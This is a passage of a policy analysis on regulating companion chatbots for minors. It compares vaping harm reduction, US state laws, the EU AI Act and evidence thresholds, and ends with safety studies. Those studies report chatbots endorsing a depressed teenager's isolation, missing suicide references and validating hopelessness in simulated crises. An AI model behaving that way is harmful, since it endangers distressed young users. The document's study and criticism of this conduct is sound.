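The British figures below come from ONS's *Adult smoking habits in the UK* and, for children, from *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products* (2026), a survey by the anti-smoking charity ASH. The US adult figures come from ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). For US students, the vaping data come from *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026), and the smoking figure comes from Goodlede's *U.S. youth smoking hits historic low of 1.4%*.

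| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who smoke, 2025 | 9% | 9.8% (whole UK) |
| Adults who vape, 2025 | About 7% | 9.9% |
| Young people who vaped in the past month | 5.2% (2025) | 7% (2026) |
| Young people who smoke | 1.4% (2025) | 4.8% (2026) |

The surveys cover different age groups and use different questions, so small gaps between their results mean little. Adult smoking has fallen by about ten percentage points in both countries since 2011, so these figures are no evidence that either rule helped adult smokers more.

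The US now seems to do better for young people, but in 2019 about 20% of US students had vaped in the past month, against 4% of British children. Juul, the brand that dominated the US market, sold pods with far more nicotine than British rules allow. The US formally had the stricter rule, but the FDA was letting vapes stay on sale while their makers prepared applications. British youth vaping doubled between 2021 and 2022 as cheap disposable vapes arrived.

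Enforcement is still weak in the US. Seaman Jones and colleagues found that 64% of students who vaped had used Geek Bar, a brand the FDA has not authorized. The US figures therefore show the results of a strict rule alongside a large illegal market, and the same could easily happen with a chatbot rule. Britain's experience suggests that limiting a dangerous feature can protect young people without a ban, but only until a company finds a new feature that the limit doesn't cover.

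### The net-effect sum

A regulator can combine the gains and losses in one sum:

net effect = (people who switch × harm each avoids) − (new users × harm each incurs)

A product can help every smoker who switches to it and still make the public worse off, because it can also harm new users. If 100,000 smokers switch and each avoids 10 units of harm, the gain is 1,000,000 units. If 500,000 new users each incur 1 unit, the loss is 500,000 units, which leaves a net gain of 500,000. At 2 units per new user, the loss equals the gain. At 3 units, the loss is 1,500,000 and the product does 500,000 units of net harm.

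It is hard to decide who counts as having switched from smoking to vaping. According to ASH's *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026), Britain's adult vapers include 3.3 million ex-smokers, 1.7 million people who still smoke and 400,000 who never smoked. ASH's youth survey implies that about 65,000 children who never smoked also vape. Some of the 3.3 million ex-smokers would have quit smoking anyway. Vaping did not reduce their smoking, so they should be counted with the new users.

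Leaving aside people who both smoke and vape, suppose half of the 3.3 million would still be smoking if they didn't vape. Then vaping helps 1.65 million people and harms about 2.1 million. It is a net benefit unless the harm to each person in the second group is more than 78% of the harm each person in the first group avoids by switching. If only one in ten would still be smoking, that limit drops to about 10%.

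The true share may be closer to one in ten. ASH cites an estimate that vaping has helped 30,000 to 50,000 extra smokers in England quit each year since 2013, if the link between vaping and quitting is causal. That is roughly 400,000 to 650,000 people, some of whom no longer vape. Vapes probably cause at least some of this quitting, because randomized trials show that nicotine vapes help more people stop smoking than patches and gum do.

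English health officials estimated in 2015 that vaping was about 95% less harmful than smoking. If so, a vaper suffers 5 units of harm for every 95 a switcher avoids, a ratio of about 5%, and vaping passes even in the pessimistic case. If vaping is only 90% less harmful, the ratio is 11% and it narrowly fails. The 95% estimate relied heavily on expert judgment, and nobody has vaped for 50 years, so the British case is good but less secure than it might seem from the number of ex-smokers.

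### Is a chatbot better than nothing?

Defenders of mental health chatbots often say a flawed chatbot is better than nothing for people who can't get therapy. This assumes that users would otherwise have nothing, and that the chatbot leaves them better off than they would be without it.

Some chatbot users have no one else to talk to. In a 2025 British survey by Internet Matters, an online safety charity, 12% of children who used chatbots gave this as a reason. Among vulnerable children, such as those with special educational needs, the figure was 23%. For most children, then, the realistic alternative to a chatbot probably includes talking to a friend or parent. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that a third of American teenagers who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person.

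These answers are a rough guide to what would happen without chatbots. Without one, a girl who says she has no one to talk to might have confided in a school counselor, or might have told nobody. In the study of student Replika users that Bernstein cites, more users said the chatbot had encouraged their contact with people than said it had replaced that contact. However, people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

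The second assumption is harder to meet than it sounds, because many people recover without treatment. Harvey Whiteford and colleagues (2013) estimated that 23% of people with untreated major depression recover within three months and 53% within a year. A chatbot has to beat those rates to be better than no treatment. People using Therabot did better than people on a waiting list, but staff were reading the messages, so the result may not hold for a chatbot without that supervision.

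Experiments on loneliness show how much a chatbot's measured benefit depends on the alternative. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that a short chat with an AI companion relieved adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In a longer experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (2026), first-year university students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting a student they didn't know, or keeping a short journal. Texting another student reduced loneliness, but the chatbot did no better than the journal. The longer study is more relevant to companion chatbots, since companies design them for use over months.

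The net-effect sum can handle these different alternatives if a regulator counts each group separately. For Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for teenagers, it might look like this:

| What users would do without Pip | Users | Effect of Pip on each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talk to nobody | 12,000 | +5 | +60,000 |
| Use a more dangerous chatbot | 20,000 | +2 | +40,000 |
| Talk to friends or family | 68,000 | −1 | −68,000 |
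| All users | 100,000 | | +32,000 |

In this example, Pip is a net benefit even though it harms two-thirds of its users. If it harmed each person in the last group by 2 units, the net effect would be 36,000 units of harm. "Better than nothing" describes only the first row, so it is a much better argument for offering Pip to isolated teenagers than for offering it to everyone. Researchers could estimate all three effects in a trial by asking teenagers beforehand whom they talk to and reporting the results for each group.

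### Do bans push teenagers to worse products?

Critics of bans warn that teenagers who lose a mainstream chatbot will find one with fewer safeguards. This can increase total harm even if most teenagers obey the ban. If the alternative is three times as harmful, total harm rises once more than a third of users move to it.

Britain's ban on disposable vapes offers a rare check on such predictions. Before the ban, ASH asked 102 young people who mainly used disposables what they would do. Afterwards, it asked 165 who had mainly used them what they had done:

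| Response to the ban | Predicted in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke more, or start smoking | 13% | 2% |
| Stop vaping | 25% | 43% |

Far fewer turned to cigarettes than had expected to. But the samples are small, and 40% of the second group didn't know or wouldn't say how their smoking had changed. Reusable vapes also remained on sale, so people could keep vaping instead of switching to cigarettes or quitting. Among those who kept vaping, 47% said they still got disposables, though some may have confused them with similar-looking reusable ones.

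Online products seem easier to replace. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied US states that required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for its main noncompliant rival rose by 48%. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose by 24%. These figures include adults and count searches rather than visits, but they suggest that many users switched sites instead of stopping.

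Companion chatbots are probably more like the websites than the vapes, because a teenager can find another one in a minute for free. But a teenager attached to one particular character may not want a substitute. Researchers could settle much of this by tracking which apps the same teenagers use before and after a company removes minors. Until someone does, the risk that teenagers will switch is a good reason to enforce a ban against obscure products as well as famous ones, but it is only weak evidence that any ban will fail.

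### When a product creates its own demand

The argument for harm reduction applies only when people would continue a risky behavior anyway. Drug users were already sharing needles when the first needle exchanges opened. By contrast, few teenagers confided in companion chatbots before companies released and advertised them. A company that says teenagers will use companions anyway may have helped create that habit.

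An exchange also gains nothing when more people inject, while a company with subscribers or advertisers earns more when more people use its product for longer. Suppose Pip's developer runs an advertising campaign that attracts another 50,000 teenagers who would otherwise have talked to friends or family. If each is harmed by 1 unit, the net benefit of 32,000 becomes a net harm of 18,000, although Pip hasn't changed. Something similar can happen with vapes. ASH found that 39% of British children who had tried vaping had never smoked.

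A product marketed as safer can also keep people in a habit they might have given up. Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes to worried smokers, and machines did measure less tar in the smoke. But smokers inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and switching did little or nothing to reduce their risk of disease. Similarly, a safety badge could lead parents to allow a chatbot they would otherwise have refused, even if its safeguards failed in long conversations.

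A developer that defends a companion chatbot as harm reduction should have to show what its users were using before, if anything. If most of them left a more dangerous chatbot or had nobody to talk to, the argument is strong. If most had never used a companion chatbot, the developer is creating a new risk, and its product should be compared with using no companion chatbot at all.

The closest equivalent to a needle exchange would be a chatbot that a health service or charity offered to people waiting for therapy. It would still need testing, but its provider would have no financial reason to prolong conversations or recruit teenagers who already had someone to talk to.

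## Permission with conditions: risk assessments, audits and banned features

Most laws on chatbots and children fall between the permissive standard and proof before sale. They let a developer offer its product if it meets set duties, such as assessing risks, hiring an auditor or removing certain features. Some of these duties require evidence that the product is safe, while others require only evidence that the developer has tried to make it safe. Similarly, a school's evacuation plan is useful to a fire inspector, but the inspector has to watch a drill to see whether the children would get out.

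### What twelve state laws share

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that 12 US states had passed by September 1, 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, such as reasonable measures to block sexual content. Several prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

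Laws usually make a crisis protocol a condition of offering a chatbot. California's SB 243, for example, prohibits a companion chatbot from talking to users unless the operator maintains such a protocol and publishes the details. The clause doesn't require the operator to test whether the protocol works, so it falls short of proof before sale. Oregon's law goes further by requiring providers to use clinical best practices to decide how a chatbot responds to someone who still talks of suicide after receiving a crisis number.

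Little evidence supports the duty to disclose. *Debate*, an article on conversational AI and young people's mental health, finds no clear evidence that people use chatbots in harmful ways because they think the chatbots are human, or that reminders that a chatbot is not human make conversations safer. But a reminder is easy to add, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it.

Connecticut has gone further. Its law forbids a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The wording is close to that of AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Read literally, it would also require proof of zero harm.

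Congress has not replaced this patchwork with a national rule. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump warned states not to regulate it either. States are also using older laws. Eight of them sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

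### SB 1119: what the operator has to produce

California's SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, demands much more than SB 243. Legislators called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and passed it 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children may use. The operator has to consider four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use might cause:

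- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- illegal discrimination

The phrase "a reasonable child" could be a serious weakness. An operator might argue that it does not have to assess harm that only a depressed or bereaved child would suffer, although those children are among the most at risk. A court might reject that reading by applying the tort rule that protects people who were already ill when they were harmed.

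The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for each harm and describe the methods. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks has to explain why. But the law sets no pass mark. If tests showed that Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for teenagers, mishandled one in five suicidal messages, its developer would have to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risk, but could then launch without showing that the rate had fallen to any particular level.

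The other duties vary in how much they reveal about safety:

| Duty | What satisfies it | Safety or effort? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | A summary of test results and methods | Some evidence of safety, but no pass mark |
| Mitigation | Documented, reasonable measures against the risks found | Effort |
| Default limits | Settings that only a parent can change | Neither, but easy to check |
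| Preventing 14 harmful behaviors | Reasonable measures | Effort |
| Testing the controls | Trials with children and parents every two years | Evidence that families can use the controls |
| Independent audit | A report on whether the operator followed suitable policies | Mostly effort |

The default limits are the most concrete part of the law. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot can't send push notifications, and it can draw on earlier conversations only in limited cases. The time cap would protect heavy users, who may be harmed even when the average user benefits. However, it applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches the limit on Pip can open a rival app.

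The 14 behaviors include encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot also may not try to treat a child's mental health unless the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Since the law requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent these behaviors, a prosecutor with a transcript in which Pip tells a 14-year-old that it loves her would still have to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate.

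### Audits that few people will read

Under SB 1119, large operators need an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before their first launch if that is later, and then every two years. They also need one before releasing a modification that their own assessment shows is riskier. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A start-up could therefore launch Pip in 2027 and go more than four years before an auditor has to read its risk assessment.

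The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The report must document any testing of whether the safeguards worked, which is the closest the audit comes to evidence of safety. But the auditor doesn't have to run any tests. If the operator's tests were weak, the auditor could describe them accurately and still provide little evidence of how the chatbot behaves.

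A related law, AB 1405, should at least make the auditors more independent. From 2029 they must register with the state, and may not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would compromise their objectivity (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 1119 contains two alternative audit sections, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 passed. The one that should now take effect omits a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

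The state's attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can obtain the full report only "for cause". The full report is confidential, and the public sees a high-level summary on the operator's website. There are good reasons to keep trade secrets and children's conversations private, but test results need not contain either. Without those results, parents can't tell which chatbot handles a crisis best.

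Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $500 million, which is large enough to make companies take the paperwork seriously.

Families can sue only over violations of certain duties, such as those on crisis response, default limits and the 14 behaviors, and they must prove that the violation caused a child actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Families can't sue an operator for skipping its risk assessment or audit.

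### What the drafts would have required

Earlier versions of SB 1119, recorded by CalMatters (2026), would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor. They would also have required full audit reports to be sent to the attorney general and allowed punitive damages. The first requirement was the most important loss, because it concerned how safe the chatbot was rather than the steps the operator had taken to make it safe.

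A parallel bill, AB 2023, never reached a final vote. According to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026), legislators moved it to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, at the request of Senator Padilla, an author of SB 1119. The legislature passed SB 1119 the next day. Legislators had already amended the two bills to match, so they probably shelved AB 2023 as redundant.

One draft of AB 2023 would have required better evidence than SB 1119 now does. An operator would have had to estimate the likelihood of each harm, consider children's known vulnerabilities and the differences between age groups, and draw on data from actual use. SB 1119 doesn't list any of these. An operator could include them voluntarily, but bad results might help someone who later sued.

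### New York's list of banned features

New York took a different approach in S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features", including outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. An operator has to treat every user as a child and withhold these features unless it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor.

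This makes violations much easier to prove. An investigator in the attorney general's office could open an account, skip the age check and start chatting. If Pip wrote "I missed you today," the state would have evidence of a violation that carries a penalty of up to $25,000. It wouldn't need to find an injured child or show that the developer had been careless, because the legislature has in effect already decided that these features are too dangerous for minors.

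It is less clear that the evidence supports all 12 bans. One forbids a chatbot to use personal information the user revealed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make a lonely teenager less likely to come to depend on a relationship with Pip. But if a girl mentioned suicide on Monday night, the ban would also seem to stop Pip from taking that into account on Tuesday. New York's text lacks the exception in California's restriction on memory for information needed to keep a child safe.

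The law also applies well beyond companion apps, to almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for customer service, internal business use and some narrow tools. A homework chatbot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so a general-purpose chatbot would not be. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version of the law, arguing that it would effectively ban minors from useful educational tools. This seems exaggerated for a chatbot that can answer questions without flattery or feigned emotion. The claim is nearly true of Pip, because the law would stop Pip from implying a relationship, which is central to being a companion.

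Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to know "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A developer that proved one of the features harmless could not use that evidence to get permission to offer it. The attorney general can add companionship features to the list by regulation, but the law includes no process for a developer to get one removed.

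### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans the most exploitative systems and will place duties on others it classes as high-risk. Article 5(1)(b), quoted by the law firm Wiggin, bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if they materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI EU Commission Guidance* gives the example of a game that monitors children and uses personalized rewards to keep them hooked.

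A regulator has to show that the system exploited a vulnerability, distorted behavior and was likely to cause significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that the regulator doesn't have to prove the company meant to exploit anyone, because the effect is enough. The regulator also doesn't have to wait for an injury. But proving all three elements against a companion chatbot that slowly makes teenagers dependent could be almost as difficult as proving causation in court, and the company can keep selling the chatbot in the meantime.

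Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test their systems, check the quality of their data and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them. According to National Law Review, the rules for uses such as employment, education and credit now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices follow in 2028. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026.

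Companion chatbots are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties probably won't apply to Pip. The list does include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits or to reclaim them. If such a system worked like Robodebt, the agency and its supplier would have duties before anyone received a debt notice.

The rules differ in who has to prove what:

| Rule | What the company must do first | What an enforcer must prove | Who checks |
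| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol | A broken duty that injured the user | Injured users, by suing |
| SB 1119 | Assess risks and take reasonable measures | A skipped duty or inadequate measures | Auditors, prosecutors and harmed children |
| S9051B | Check a user's age before offering banned features | A banned feature reached a known minor or unchecked user | Attorney general |
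| EU ban on exploitation | Nothing | Exploitation, distorted behavior and likely significant harm | EU or national authorities |
| EU high-risk duties | Test the system and document compliance | A broken duty | Usually the provider itself, then authorities |

In the EU, the authority that checks a chatbot can depend on who built the underlying model. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU's AI Office has exclusive power over a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model. A start-up that built Pip on another company's model would usually answer to a national authority.

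### Paperwork and the distressed teenager

Critics of these laws argue that a company can comply with them without making its chatbot safe. In *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026) imagine a distressed teenager who turns to a companion chatbot late at night. The teenager's safety depends on what the chatbot writes next, and a protocol in the company's files is no evidence of what that will be. They warn that regulation could become "safety theatre".

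Their main evidence comes from Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*. A researcher posed as a teenager in three situations, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, with each of 25 popular chatbots. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them:

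| | Companion chatbots | General-purpose chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response was appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognized the need for further help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

All ten general-purpose chatbots had a published policy on self-harm content, compared with seven of the 15 companion chatbots. Having a policy was therefore associated with better behavior, but more than a quarter of conversations with general-purpose chatbots still contained no referral.

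The 2025 study was small and used fictional teenagers. A later review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reports that newer models respond much better when a young person mentions suicide explicitly. It also describes a test in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. Results that vary this much between models and situations are a good reason to test each product rather than assume a protocol works.

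Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want independent auditors to run standard crisis scenarios, with explicit thresholds for failure, public results and a new test after every major update. SB 1119, which became law after they wrote their paper, requires a new risk assessment after substantial changes but doesn't set failure thresholds or standard scenarios. Adding them needn't cost much. An auditor could run 300 simulated crisis conversations without involving any children, and repeat the test for each new model.

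Industry groups, by contrast, say the duties are already too prescriptive. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed an early version of SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, though CalChamber also called the bill "an important step in the right direction" in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). Opponents still considered the June version too prescriptive and burdensome, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). But the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that AB 2023 did not go far enough, according to the same committee's *AB 2023*.

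Both complaints can be right, because a law can dictate many details and still require little evidence of safety. SB 1119 limits how long a child may chat but not how often the chatbot may mishandle a suicidal message. Legislators could answer both sides by setting more thresholds for chatbot behavior and fewer rules on design. For example, an operator might be allowed to offer longer sessions if its chatbot passed a demanding independent test. The default limits would still make sense for untested chatbots.

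Crisis tests also have limits, because they measure a chatbot's replies rather than their effects on users. In a study of 1,298 people, participants who used a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some participants left out important details, and others didn't follow good advice. Similarly, a chatbot might pass every crisis scenario but fail to get a real teenager to call for help. The scenarios also wouldn't detect gradual dependency.

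### The Validity Case

The study of 1,298 people is one of several that Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use to argue for a broader burden of proof. Under their proposal, an institution that relies on AI in ways that seriously affect people would have to produce a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. An assessor would check three things:

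- **Construct validity:** whether the system measures what the institution says it measures.
- **Internal validity:** whether the evidence supports the conclusion in the setting studied.
- **External validity:** whether the conclusion also holds for the people and circumstances in which the institution will use the system.

Suppose an employer automatically rejects applicants whom a model expects to leave within a year, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making three claims: that the model can predict who will leave, that leaving early shows a lack of diligence, and that rejecting these applicants improves hiring. Accurate predictions about past employees support only part of the first claim. People also leave because of bad managers or better offers, and the employer has no data on applicants it never hired. Mukundan and colleagues would require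 the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence and stop automatic rejections until it had better evidence.

An omitted factor can even reverse the apparent effect of a product. Suppose Pip's developer finds that teenagers who use it more are happier. If *X*₁ is hours of use and *X*₂ is support from parents, the slope the developer observes when it ignores parental support is:

*b*₁ = *β*₁ + *β*₂ × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) / Var(*X*₁)

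Here *β*₁ is the true effect of an hour of use and *β*₂ is the effect of a unit of parental support. The last fraction is how much support tends to rise with each extra hour, perhaps because supportive parents are more willing to pay for Pip. If *β*₁ is −0.5, *β*₂ is 4 and the fraction is 0.25, the observed slope is +0.5. Each hour of Pip does harm but looks beneficial in the data. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer would have to measure parental support or run a randomized trial.

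Even a good trial supports only the claim it tested. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, those with access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems, but when the researchers took it away, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided the problem. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4 helps students finish exercises but contradicts the claim that it helps them learn.

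After reviewing a Validity Case, the assessor would reach one of four findings:

| Finding | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it |
| The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

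The developer would provide evidence of what a system can do, and the organization using it would have to show that the evidence applies to its own setting. Where the stakes are high, someone independent should judge whether it does. The people affected would not have to prove the system wrong. Robodebt's debts, which were calculated by averaging income, would have failed this test at the outset.

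The proposal fits decisions about people, such as hiring and welfare, better than companion chatbots. Pip's developer could try to avoid the burden by claiming nothing, as companies do to avoid medical device rules. Mukundan and colleagues partly anticipate this by including claims that an interface conveys, so a chatbot that presents itself as a caring friend might be making one. But a regulator would still have to work out what that claim was. It would be simpler to require the developer of any chatbot that many minors use to provide evidence on fixed questions, such as how it responds in a crisis and whether it displaces friends.

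Nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases lead to better decisions. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. They would measure success by whether assessors reach consistent judgments, people get effective remedies and decisions improve, rather than by how much documentation companies produce.

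## How user vulnerability changes the evidence needed

The more users could lose from a chatbot, and the less they could gain, the surer a regulator should be that it does good before allowing it. Vulnerable users often have more to lose, which is the usual reason for demanding stronger evidence. But they may also have more to gain, and a formula from medicine shows how to weigh the two.

### The evidence threshold

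Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain that a patient has lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing this idea of a threshold to medicine in 1975.

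The same reasoning works for a product that could turn out to be good or bad. Suppose a good product brings each user a benefit *B*, a bad one costs each user a loss *H*, and *p* is the probability that the product is good. If withholding it is worth 0, the expected value of deploying it is:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Deployment is the better choice when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives the evidence threshold:

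*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm.

| Users | *B* | *H* | Evidence threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Vulnerable users with more to lose | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Vulnerable users with more to lose and more to gain | 3 | 9 | 75% |

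Suppose a regulator initially thinks that Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for teenagers, is as likely to be good as bad. The developer runs a study that a good chatbot would pass 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If Pip passes, the probability that it is good rises to 80%. That is enough for the users in the first and third rows but not for those in the second. Passing a second, independent study of the same quality would raise the probability to 94%, which is enough for all of them.

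Vulnerability can therefore be a reason for access as well as for caution. If the probability that Pip is good reaches 90%, deploying it is worth 0.8 units to each ordinary user and 1.8 units to each user in the third row. Excluding third-row users to protect them would then deprive the people who need Pip most. A teenager with nobody to talk to might be in the third row, while an equally fragile teenager who already sees a good therapist might be in the second.

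Vulnerability can also change *p*. A chatbot that helps most people may still be bad for people with depression, so a trial that leaves them out provides weaker evidence about whether the chatbot is good for them. The developer may need results from the vulnerable group itself, just as researchers can't always use data on adults in place of data on children.

### What the formula leaves out

Someone has to decide how bad a harm is compared with a benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the original model didn't explicitly include the values of the person deciding, and they add a weight for those values. If a parent gives a harm twice the weight a developer does, *H* rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold from 50% to 67%, even though the two agree on all the facts.

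The formula also leaves out consent and rights. Consent can justify letting an adult take a risk, but not a 12-year-old. As for rights, many people would object to Pip deceiving teenagers into believing it was a real person, even if this relieved their loneliness.

Finally, the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A product can pass because it slightly helps many confident people, even though it badly hurts a few distressed ones. Some people would accept that tradeoff, but a regulator that accepts it should say so.

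### Which users fare worse

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

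People who used the chatbot for longer each day finished the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

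Participants who tended to form strong attachments or to avoid their own emotions were lonelier at the end of the study, and those who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory.

The random assignment of topics provides slightly better evidence. Personal conversations seemed to reduce socializing among people who already socialized little, but to reduce dependence among people who started out most dependent. If both results are real, personal conversations harm one vulnerable group and help another. But the results come from a long list of comparisons, so one or both could be due to chance.

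Other studies also suggest that averages hide a lot of variation between users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. But users who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and users who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, found that identical systems intensified users' existing emotional states, whether good or bad.

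*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. The researchers adjusted for the high dropout rate, but they couldn't assign who used the app, so some people who kept using it for companionship may have been getting worse anyway. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and such use was associated with lower well-being. Companion chatbots may therefore be most likely to hurt the people who have the most to gain from them.

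### How chatbots treat simulated teenagers and people in crisis

Trying an untested chatbot on suicidal teenagers would be unethical, so researchers pose as teenagers or have a language model do so. In one such test, by Brewster and colleagues, companion chatbots responded appropriately to only 22% of simulated teenage crises.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked each of ten therapy and companion bots to endorse six bad ideas. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. None supported trying cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Three endorsed her wish to join those friends "in eternity", apparently missing the reference to suicide. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, Sobowale, Humphrey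 and Zhao (2025) found a similar pattern in five chatbots they tested in 2024. The chatbots mostly avoided harmful statements (89% of ratings were good) but were poor at monitoring and assessing risk (39%).

These studies were small, and the chatbots are now old. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated conversations with six more recent products. A language model played six suicidal characters, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow, and another counted harmful behaviors such as validating hopelessness or discouraging professional help. The companion apps averaged 15.1 per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots 5.0. The share of conversations with at least five was:

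| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviors |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

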